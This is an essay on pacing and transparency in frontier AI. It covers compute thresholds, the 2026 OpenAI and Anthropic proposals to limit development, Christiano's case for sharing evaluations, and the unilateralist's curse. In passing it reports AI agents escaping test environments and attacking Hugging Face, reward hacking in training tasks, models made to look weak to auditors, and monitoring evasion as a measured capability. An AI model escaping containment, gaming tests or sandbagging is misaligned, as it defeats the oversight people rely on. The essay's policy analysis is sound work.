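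In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward California's threshold, as the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The law's strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to a summary in the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

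When European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, the Commission said it would cover GPT-4 and probably Gemini. OpenAI and Google had not published the compute used to train either model. Epoch estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and no known model had reached the US threshold. Without outside estimates, only the developers could have said which models each threshold would cover.

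A fixed compute threshold soon covers many more models than it did at first. Epoch estimates that Gemini Ultra's training compute was already five times the European threshold when Google announced the model in December 2023. The table shows when three developers of different sizes would cross each threshold if their training compute grew fourfold a year, the rate Sevilla estimated.

| Largest training run in December 2023 | Crosses 10²⁵ FLOP | Crosses 10²⁶ FLOP |
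|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Already over | June 2024 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | June 2024 | February 2026 |
| 5 × 10²³ FLOP | February 2026 | October 2027 |

A developer a tenth of the size crosses the threshold about 20 months later. Because there are more small developers than large ones, the number of models above the threshold grows faster each year. The dates in the table are rough. xAI's Grok 3, the first model that Epoch thought had passed 10²⁶, came out in February 2025, eight months later than in the table. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵. In a forecast published that year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

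A fixed compute threshold also misses increasingly capable models. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every nine months (the rate Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition), a developer could have matched Gemini Ultra with less than 10²⁵ FLOP by about September 2025.

Legislators could tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that setting it at a tenth of that run's size would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But then a developer could work out its legal duties only if somebody kept publishing the size of the largest run. California has chosen regular review instead. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions, and the law requires it to prefer definitions that people outside the company can verify.

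Training compute only partly meets that test. Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra has a fivefold margin of error, so the true figure could be anywhere from 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator could use such an estimate to decide whom to question, but not to prove that a developer had crossed the American threshold.

### Official reports and confidential ones

Governments also publish their own trend data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. The institute aimed to show trends rather than compare developers, so a company could learn the pace of progress from the report without learning which rival was ahead.

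The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on Epoch's compute estimates and METR's time horizons. More than 30 countries nominated advisers to it. A minister who cites one of its figures can expect ministers elsewhere to have the same document, which helps in a negotiation even when the figure is already well known.

If the purpose is regulation, though, developers could give their figures to governments in confidence. California already keeps some developer reports confidential. According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, the law exempts reports of critical safety incidents and developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally from the state's public records law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence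 for later rules, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and government bodies check what they say.

Confidential reporting can replace much of the need for public trend data when one government has authority over every developer that matters. In the example of the two labs, neither would need to trust the other if a regulator could force both to slow down. Confidential reporting works less well across borders, because an American company can't see what a Chinese regulator has learned, and might not believe it if told.

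Governments also receive only the information the law requires. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, but the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That November, experts convened by the governor recommended broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Such a cap would require a measure of self-improvement other than training compute.

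### The 2026 proposals to pace AI development

AI companies began looking for such measures themselves in 2026. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November he published OpenAI's record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

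Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They also said OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports.

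The loss in a scaling law is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, so GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7. On average, the model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely options. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be.

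The measure has the practical advantage that it has continued to track progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Once models answer every question on a test correctly, their scores can't show that they are still below some dangerous level, but the loss can keep falling.

#### Whose text, and whose tokens?

Developers can't yet compare their losses. OpenAI measures its loss on private code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses its own code. The companies also divide text into tokens differently, an objection Davidmanheim raised on the day of Pachocki's proposal (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one splits the words into 130 tokens, its loss is 1.0 per token. If the other splits them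 into 200, its loss is 0.65 per token, which would already have crossed a limit of 0.68.

Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, and everyone could measure it on the same text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project think a third party could put together a shared dataset fairly easily. Until someone does, rivals can't check a company's claim that it has stopped at its limit. The OpenAI essays don't name an outside verifier.

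#### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. But he objected that the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows.

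A limit on loss could have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 149 for o3. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5, and the later o3 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o.

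Kaplan also expected companies to respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. Anthropic had evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on, had contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan proposed also tracking how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

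Anthropic's index shows how public trend research can help here. It builds on a method that Epoch AI published, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. The method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model on one scale, so two models can receive comparable scores without taking all the same tests. Anthropic could score OpenAI's released models this way without access to OpenAI's private code, and OpenAI or anyone else could score Anthropic's released models too.

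#### Cheating, and progress that companies save up

A company subject to a capability limit has a reason to make its model look weak. Perplexity depends on the probability a model gives to the text that comes next, so a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, the worst possible score. Larsen and colleagues point out that such a model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but might struggle to judge a company that changed its training objective for a plausible reason. Leaderboards give companies the opposite incentive, so a company might report one figure to an auditor and advertise a much better one to customers.

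Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Someone could leak or steal those methods, or a company could break the agreement and catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity, because it would gain time and developers could improve the limit later. They would prefer one that also restricted research into better algorithms.

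Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November, under which a developer would wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic would begin with a 14-day trial, according to the technology outlet InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). A limit measured in days is much easier to compare than one measured in perplexity. But rivals can't see what a company does with an unreleased model, so they would have to rely on inspectors or the company's honesty. InfoQ also quotes online commenters who suspected that both companies wanted to hold back their competition.

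### What the companies' figures reveal to rivals

Developers have also begun to publish estimates of how much AI contributes to their own research. These estimates are closer to the data that a cap on self-improvement would need. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress and said humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

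These figures are hard to compare, because leading a task is different from finishing it sooner. Even if Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly, and the rest had taken as long as before, the whole would have gone only about 35% faster. An agreement would need one definition, and someone outside the companies to apply it. METR has made a start with an independent assessment of how much AI sped up Anthropic's research in October.

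Such figures seem to reach legislators. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in November that a report on AI speeding up Anthropic's development had led to fears of catastrophe, which similar evidence from OpenAI had increased. More members of Congress were calling for bans on recursive self-improvement. However, the California governor's office also cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments, so lawmakers had reasons to act besides the companies' figures.

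Investors can read the same figures as good news. Anthropic's shares began trading that week at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, though there is no evidence that its research estimates affected the price.

Rivals learn little about methods from any of this, but they may learn where to spend. Pachocki's graph showed that OpenAI's loss had been falling much faster over the past year, which Larsen and colleagues called a remarkable acceleration. A company whose pretraining had stalled could take that as proof that improvement was still possible. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows how much a company can gain from reinforcement learning, but rivals have been able to see that since OpenAI released o1 in 2024. They could also have seen the overall pace in public data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast over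 two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration beginning in April 2024.

A published limit might also become a target. OpenAI and Anthropic already compete over METR's time horizons, and a company outside the agreement could treat a loss of 0.68 as the next record to beat. At present it would have trouble doing so, because it can't tell what loss on its own code would match 0.68 on OpenAI's. A shared dataset would remove that obstacle and make an agreement much easier to enforce. But if the scores were public, every company could also see how far it was from the leader, which the race models suggest can be dangerous when the gap is small.

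The companies could avoid some of this by giving their scores to an auditor who announced only whether each score was below the limit. Two companies that trusted the auditor would have the assurance they needed to slow down without learning each other's scores. The evaluators in Kaplan's proposal, who would have access inside the companies, could do this job if the companies couldn't stop them from announcing a breach.

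## Whether sharing capability information reduces risk on balance

An auditor who announced only whether a company was below a limit would teach the public very little about AI. In July 2023 Paul Christiano argued in an online post for much more openness than this. He wanted researchers to publish the tests they give to agents that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, along with the results for particular agents and descriptions of what those agents did well and badly. He would even include small improvements in agent design that researchers couldn't easily separate from the results. He accepted that this might attract more investment in AI, but he thought it would still significantly reduce the risk of AI escaping human control.

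At the time, he ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. He wrote the post at the team's request but spoke only for himself. He said he had supported the team's work because he already thought measuring capabilities was valuable. He didn't consider the post a complete or convincing argument, but it is still the fullest statement of the case for sharing.

### Who underestimates AI, and what they do when they find out

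Christiano's first premise is that developers and governments underestimate what AI can do. A company that underestimates its model will spend too little on security, because the right amount depends on how much harm a thief could do with the model. It may also wrongly assume that the model can't distinguish a test from real use, and so trust a reassuring test result. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

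His second premise is that clear evidence affects policy more than it affects investment. Many people were already expanding AI as fast as they could and running short of chips and trained scientists, so one more enthusiast would add little. Governments and the people who set safety rules inside companies seemed to him more responsive to clear evidence and consensus.

Christiano also thought that the people doing most to speed AI up would learn the least from published results, because they worked with the models every day. This is in tension with his first premise, because publication can't do much to make developers more careful if they already know what their models can do. Both claims could be true of different people in the same company, since an engineer may know things that the head of security doesn't.

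A developer that learns something from capability information may not become more cautious. By Cottier's account, DeepMind and Google underestimated models like GPT-3 and built their own once they realized this. The clearest effect of the evidence was to make them hurry, although it might have persuaded them to take more precautions.

### A day gained now and half a day returned

Christiano's remaining premise is that speeding AI up now uses up improvements that would otherwise come later. If companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on agents, easy improvements to agents will pile up, and AI could suddenly become much more capable when investment in agents arrives. If people make some of those improvements early, fewer will be left to make all at once.

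He guessed that if work on agents brought AI forward by one day in 2023, it would slow later progress by about half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day would be about twice as valuable once AI was very powerful, because researchers could study dangerous systems directly and governments would be paying attention.

Speeding up AI progress by a day has a net effect of rv − 1 days, where r is the number of days returned later and v is the value of a later day relative to a present one. Christiano's guesses of r = 0.5 and v = 2 give a net effect of zero. If no time is returned, the net loss is a full day. If half a day is returned but later days are worth no more than present ones, the loss is half a day. At the top of his range, with 0.9 days returned and later days worth double, there is a net gain of 0.8 days.

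Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing capability information in general were 5 to 10 times the costs of acceleration. He had already reduced those costs because he thought slower progress later would cancel some of the harm. The ratio depends on the size of that reduction, and he didn't give a figure for it.

Suppose acceleration does 100 units of harm and slower progress later cancels 80 of them. The net harm is then 20 units, and benefits 5 to 10 times as large are 100 to 200 units. If progress doesn't slow later, the net harm is 100 units, and the same benefits are only one to two times as large. If progress does slow later but the time gained is worth no more than time now, the slowdown cancels only 40 units, so the net harm is 60. The table repeats the calculation for two other starting points.

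| Share of harm cancelled, on Christiano's view | Benefits ÷ costs if nothing is returned | Benefits ÷ costs if later days are worth no more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 to 5 | 3.3 to 6.7 |
| 80% | 1 to 2 | 1.7 to 3.3 |
| 90% | 0.5 to 1 | 0.9 to 1.8 |

The benefits of sharing still far exceed the harms in the top row, but sharing may do more harm than good in the bottom one. Christiano called himself ambivalent about whether extra investment was harmful at all, which suggests he thought the slowdown would cancel most of the harm. If so, his conclusion is less secure than a ratio of 5 to 10 suggests.

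Christiano's example of the slowdown was computer chips. If AI companies bought every available chip, they could train bigger models the next year, but the next increase would have to wait for the manufacturer TSMC to make more, and the one after that for new factories. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *AI #23* (Mowshowitz, 2023) that chipmakers respond to demand, so buying chips sooner also leads them to expand sooner. Christiano partly agreed. In a footnote he put the number of days returned well below zero for better or more plentiful chips, meaning that progress in chips also speeds up later progress. By his reasoning, a chart that leads someone to build a chip factory is therefore worse than one that leads someone to improve an agent.

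Another commenter pointed out that the calculation assumes the next big advance won't itself be catastrophic. If people don't survive that advance, they can't use the extra time later.

### Three objections from other researchers

Another reason Christiano was relaxed about agents was that he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. The agents he had in mind break a task into steps that a person can read and judge. They can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model, which he thought less likely to deceive its developers.

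Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubted that agents would stay like this. He expected developers to train them with reinforcement learning on whole tasks, rewarding the final result, which would move more of the planning inside the model, where nobody could read it. He called this "among the worst ways AI could develop" for anyone trying to make it safe, but guessed that sharing information about capabilities was still good overall. Christiano replied that either liking openness about capabilities or liking better agents was enough reason to support sharing.

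Another commenter thought Christiano should have started with the counterfactual effect, and gave the example of ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody had told to destroy humanity. If people are going to build such agents anyway, it is clearly better for researchers to try a weaker version first under controlled conditions. It is harder to defend building a better version than anyone would otherwise have tried, or building it much sooner. The commenter admitted that researchers often can't tell in advance which of these they are doing.

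This view is compatible with Shevlane and Dafoe, who don't let researchers excuse a publication by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, if they mean other researchers and this view means people like the builder of ChaosGPT. Researchers can agree on a rule and hold each other to it, so each should consider what would happen if everyone followed it. The person who built ChaosGPT was never going to follow such a rule, so researchers can reasonably treat that person's behaviour as given.

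Nate Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In a 2023 survey of safety researchers, he agreed that seeing what AI can do was probably necessary, but he didn't think anyone had "any workable plan" for what to do on learning that dangerous capabilities had arrived. He thought developers might adjust their models until the warning signs disappeared, or carry on regardless. Evaluations might also give false reassurance by measuring the wrong things. He would have preferred immediate hard limits on AI capabilities, perhaps with evaluations helping to enforce them.

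Soares's objection lowers the estimated benefits in Christiano's ratio, and the arithmetic about days does not measure benefits. If nobody acts on a warning, the warning does not justify even a small amount of acceleration.

### What can go wrong when evaluators publish

Christiano also co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) with 20 others. The paper recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities and report what they find, but it also lists the dangers of publishing evaluations. It warns that a result showing that AI can do something new and dangerous could prompt governments to start weapons programmes or find new ways to oppress their citizens digitally, and compares this to the discovery that an atomic bomb was possible.

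If a developer shares its test scores before releasing a model, competitors learn that a better product is coming and may also rush out their own with less safety work. Scores for dangerous capabilities often reveal how capable the model is overall, so they too may show a competitor that it is falling behind. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers tell each other promptly about unexpected alignment problems (cases where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend) while saying little about how they trained the model. For dangerous capabilities, developers would report only when a model had crossed a high threshold, and would save the details until release.

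Other hazards come from the test materials:

- Someone could train a model on a set of questions about weapons and make it better at answering them.
- Evaluators often need clever prompts or extra training to bring out a model's full abilities, and an attacker could use the same methods on a similar model.
- A model that researchers have deliberately made dangerous for a study could do harm if it got out.
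- If the questions end up in training data, a model may pass the test without being any safer. Shevlane and colleagues compared deliberate cheating of this kind to Volkswagen's emissions scandal.

Leaving out such details makes the results harder to trust. In August 2023 Christiano's evaluations team reported that agents built on GPT-4 and Claude had failed its harder tasks, but left out the transcripts and the agents' designs. Mowshowitz complained that readers couldn't tell how hard the team had tried to fix simple problems, such as agents getting stuck in loops. If a little more work would have fixed them, the models were more capable than the report suggested. Even so, he was wary of publishing the full transcripts.

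*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an online post from 2024, proposes that developers share their tests privately with governments, outside evaluators and each other, and publish only a small, roughly random sample with transcripts. Outsiders could then judge the quality of the work without seeing the whole set. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, similarly tells evaluators to consider withholding safety-critical datasets, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test questions that might leak into training data.

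Trend research avoids many of these problems. A chart of training compute contains no test questions or prompts, and a forecast can't give a model new capabilities. Both can still influence investors and rivals. A scaling law is more directly useful to a developer planning a training run. One reader of Christiano's post said people should keep methods for training the underlying models private but could share evaluation results. Under that rule, scaling laws would probably stay private, even though researchers often use them for forecasting.

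### Why defenders gain less than they do in software

People who favour openness often point to computer security, where researchers routinely publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to check whether that reasoning applies to another field. They ask whether attackers would have found the information anyway, whether attackers can understand it, and how much more attackers would need before they could use it. They ask the same questions about defenders, along with how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

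Software does well on the last two points, but locks do worse. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing the locks in every building by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering does worse still, because knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

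Many uses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which are even harder to change than locks. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone and get a company to send them money. The trick worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it would need to monitor people's calls and would sometimes flag real voices as fake. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. Researchers used their detector to filter the output of Grover, an AI system that writes fake news, and the articles that remained were harder to detect.

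By this reasoning, a hacking evaluation is often safer to publish than one about impersonation or persuasion. Epoch's report on GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox gave the browser's developers something specific to do. If a report showed that a model can imitate anyone's voice from a few seconds of audio, most people could do little except be suspicious.

Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with deliberate misuse and left out the wider benefits of openness, such as holding AI companies to account. Their conclusion that publishing AI research may often help attackers more than defenders therefore doesn't contradict Christiano, who was mainly concerned with AI systems that do harm without being asked to. In an appendix, they note that when the danger is an unintended fault in the technology, developers can fix the technology itself. That makes an alignment problem more like a software flaw,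 and supports the suggestion that developers report such problems to each other quickly.

### How the 2023 premises have held up

Habryka's prediction about agents was better than Christiano's. Christiano had expected training on whole tasks to improve agents only marginally. But on Anthropic's internal capability index, which builds on Epoch's method, OpenAI's o1 scored far above GPT-4o after reinforcement learning, although the two models were equally good at predicting text. Christiano was right that models would gain more and more from working through a problem in steps, as o1 does. He had also thought that agents might become as useful as people before they had serious problems with reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers want. Anthropic's evidence in 2026 that flaws in its training tasks had contributed to real incidents counts against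 that view.

Investment in AI was far from its limit in 2023. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent over 20 times as much on computing in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2023. Christiano had claimed only that extra enthusiasm brought diminishing returns, which allows for a lot of growth. However, a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. If that is even roughly right, a single event could still make a large difference shortly before Christiano wrote his post. But ChatGPT was a product that anyone could try, and no published evaluation has had a comparable effect. Christiano also complained that people credited so many things with speeding up AI that their claims added up to far more than 100% of the variation in its pace.

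There is also no sign yet of the predicted slowdown in progress. Epoch's capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Progress might have been even faster without the investment of 2023, but nobody can test this.

The effect on policy is harder to judge. Evaluations have clearly changed what some developers do. OpenAI began treating its models as a High biological risk, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. But both companies acted on knowledge of their own models and could have done the same without publishing anything.

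Legislators were slower to react. Congress became alarmed only in September 2026, after warnings from company insiders and the attack on Hugging Face. Christiano had expected information about capabilities to drive policy unless there was a major "warning shot" of this kind, and gave the example of an AI system taking over a data centre. Some people who once hoped evaluations would persuade policymakers have concluded that they don't, at least without specific recommendations. Others reply that experts still need the results to understand what is happening.

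Soares's complaint that nobody has a plan is less true than it was, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed ways to slow down. Those proposals are still voluntary, and the two companies haven't agreed on what to measure. Christiano's estimate of the benefits depends on governments or companies acting on particular results, and none has yet committed to doing so.

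## The unilateralist's curse in decisions to publish

Christiano and Soares reached very different conclusions about the value of the same kind of research. When opinions differ this much and anyone can publish alone, the most optimistic person effectively decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that well-meaning people in this position will take harmful actions too often. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

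"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine The Progressive thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it, and their decision alone was enough to end the secrecy.

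### The model

N people all want what is best for everyone. Publishing has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good, but nobody knows V. Each person's estimate is V plus an independent random error, and each publishes if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, then each person holds back with probability F(−V), and at least one publishes with probability 1 − F(−V)^N.

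Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A forecaster publishes only if they overestimate the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. Five forecasters all hold back 42% of the time (0.84 to the fifth power), so at least one publishes 58% of the time. With twenty forecasters, the figure is 97%. The highest estimate determines whether anyone publishes, even though none of the forecasters is selfish and their average estimate is about right.

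If V is +1 instead, a single forecaster wrongly holds back 16% of the time, while five forecasters all hold back only about once in 10,000 times. Freedom to act alone is therefore an advantage when the action is good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that if one state finds a way to align AI and shares it, the others will probably adopt it.

The curse does little damage when an action is obviously terrible, provided that people judge extreme dangers as accurately as ordinary ones. At V = −3, the chance that at least one of five forecasters publishes is then less than 1%. However, Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that rare disasters leave little data, so people rely on their own models and reach very different answers. If the standard deviation of the errors is also 3, the chance that at least one of the five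 publishes is 58% again, and the harm is three times as great.

### When forecasters share the same mistake

The model assumes that everyone's errors are independent. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that real people probably have overlapping information. AI forecasters often use the same data and read each other's work, so they may all be wrong in the same direction.

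The table shows the chance of publication when V is −1, first when people's errors are independent and then when a shared mistake accounts for half the variance in each person's error.

| Who decides | Independent errors | Half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 41% |
| Any one of twenty | 97% | 65% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 11% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, because a group that thinks alike has fewer outliers. They also make voting, the obvious remedy, less effective. If everyone made exactly the same error, all four figures would be 16% and a vote would achieve nothing. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online critique, gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, so that acting with the majority means acting on one person's opinion.

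### Discounting, deferring and voting

The simplest remedy is for people to share their evidence before anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues note that this doesn't always produce agreement, and that the dispute may be about whether to share the evidence in the first place.

People can also discount their own estimates without talking to anyone. A forecaster's decision to publish changes the outcome only if everyone else has decided against it, and their reluctance is evidence that the forecaster is too optimistic. Bidders at an auction face the same problem, since the winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an estimate should be before someone acts, assuming that the values of actions and the errors in people's estimates both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. With two people,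 each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

For four forecasters, using the higher threshold cuts the chance of a mistaken publication at V = −1 from about 50% to 9%. At V = +1, at least one of them still publishes 94% of the time. To calculate the threshold, a forecaster has to know roughly how many others could publish and assume they are using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this.

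The remaining option is to let someone else decide. Even a rule that only the tallest person may act would remove the curse, because it brings the risk back to 16%. A vote lowers the risk further if people's errors are independent, and people who can't hold one can imagine its result. Bostrom and colleagues call this approach "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that people keep their own opinions but follow the group's decision. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines.

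Choosing who votes on publication is difficult. A vote among AI trend researchers would be biased towards publishing, because people who believe the research is harmful may never take it up. Outsiders could correct this bias, but they can't judge a secret without learning it. This is less of a problem for forecasts, because outsiders can consider whether a study is worth doing before anyone knows the result.

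### When one person can block publication

The same mathematics applies in reverse when everyone has to agree. If publishing is worth +1 and any one of five people can veto it, at least one of them blocks it 58% of the time. With twenty people, this rises to 97%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. An internal objection procedure, such as Epoch's, can create the same problem if one objection is enough to stop a publication.

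Critics of the idea of the curse think people are already too reluctant to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters and loss of funding among the pressures against doing so, and argues that warnings should be about specific harms. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many important advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote on releasing them among the officials who had access, though he might have won if the public had also voted.

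In 2013, Bostrom and colleagues also considered whether deferring to the group could help powerful people act together against everyone else's interests, as in a cartel of mafia bosses. An agreement among AI companies to publish only what most of them approved would carry a similar risk, since they might all prefer to withhold an embarrassing safety result.

Armstrong accepts the mathematics but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories. Forecasts don't go through anything like a drug trial before they reach readers.

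### The dispute over fission in 1939

The physicist Leo Szilard had been worried about nuclear chain reactions for over five years when he heard about uranium fission in January 1939. If each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, a bomb might be possible. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their results from Germany. Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, describes how close he came to succeeding.

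Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered Szilard's proposal with "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French team published its finding that fission released neutrons.

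The Columbia group had made the same discovery independently and sent its papers to the Physical Review in mid-March. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for withholding them. Fermi disagreed but said he would respect the majority, and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French paper arrived, he thought there was no secret left to protect. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons each fission released.

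At the end of March, Szilard's allies cabled Paris with a better plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. A group in Washington promised to cooperate, and two prominent British physicists offered support. Niels Bohr went along despite serious doubts. Joliot-Curie refused, and on 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries then started official research programmes.

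One team had overruled everyone else, as in the model. But the French had motives that the model leaves out. They wanted credit for their discoveries and feared losing funding to develop nuclear power, which Ord calls a clear conflict of interest. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive.

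A worldwide vote might not have saved the plan either, since it could easily have favoured publishing. Fermi, Bohr and the French all thought a bomb was unlikely for many years, because nobody had seriously considered separating out enough of the rare isotope uranium-235. The leading physicists shared this mistake, and Szilard, who was more worried, was the outlier.

It is also unclear how much delay secrecy would have caused. Ord reports that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a fission chain reaction within about a week of each other, so the idea was bound to spread. The measurement was harder, though, and according to Weart, only the Paris and Columbia groups were working on it at the time, and Columbia was willing to wait.

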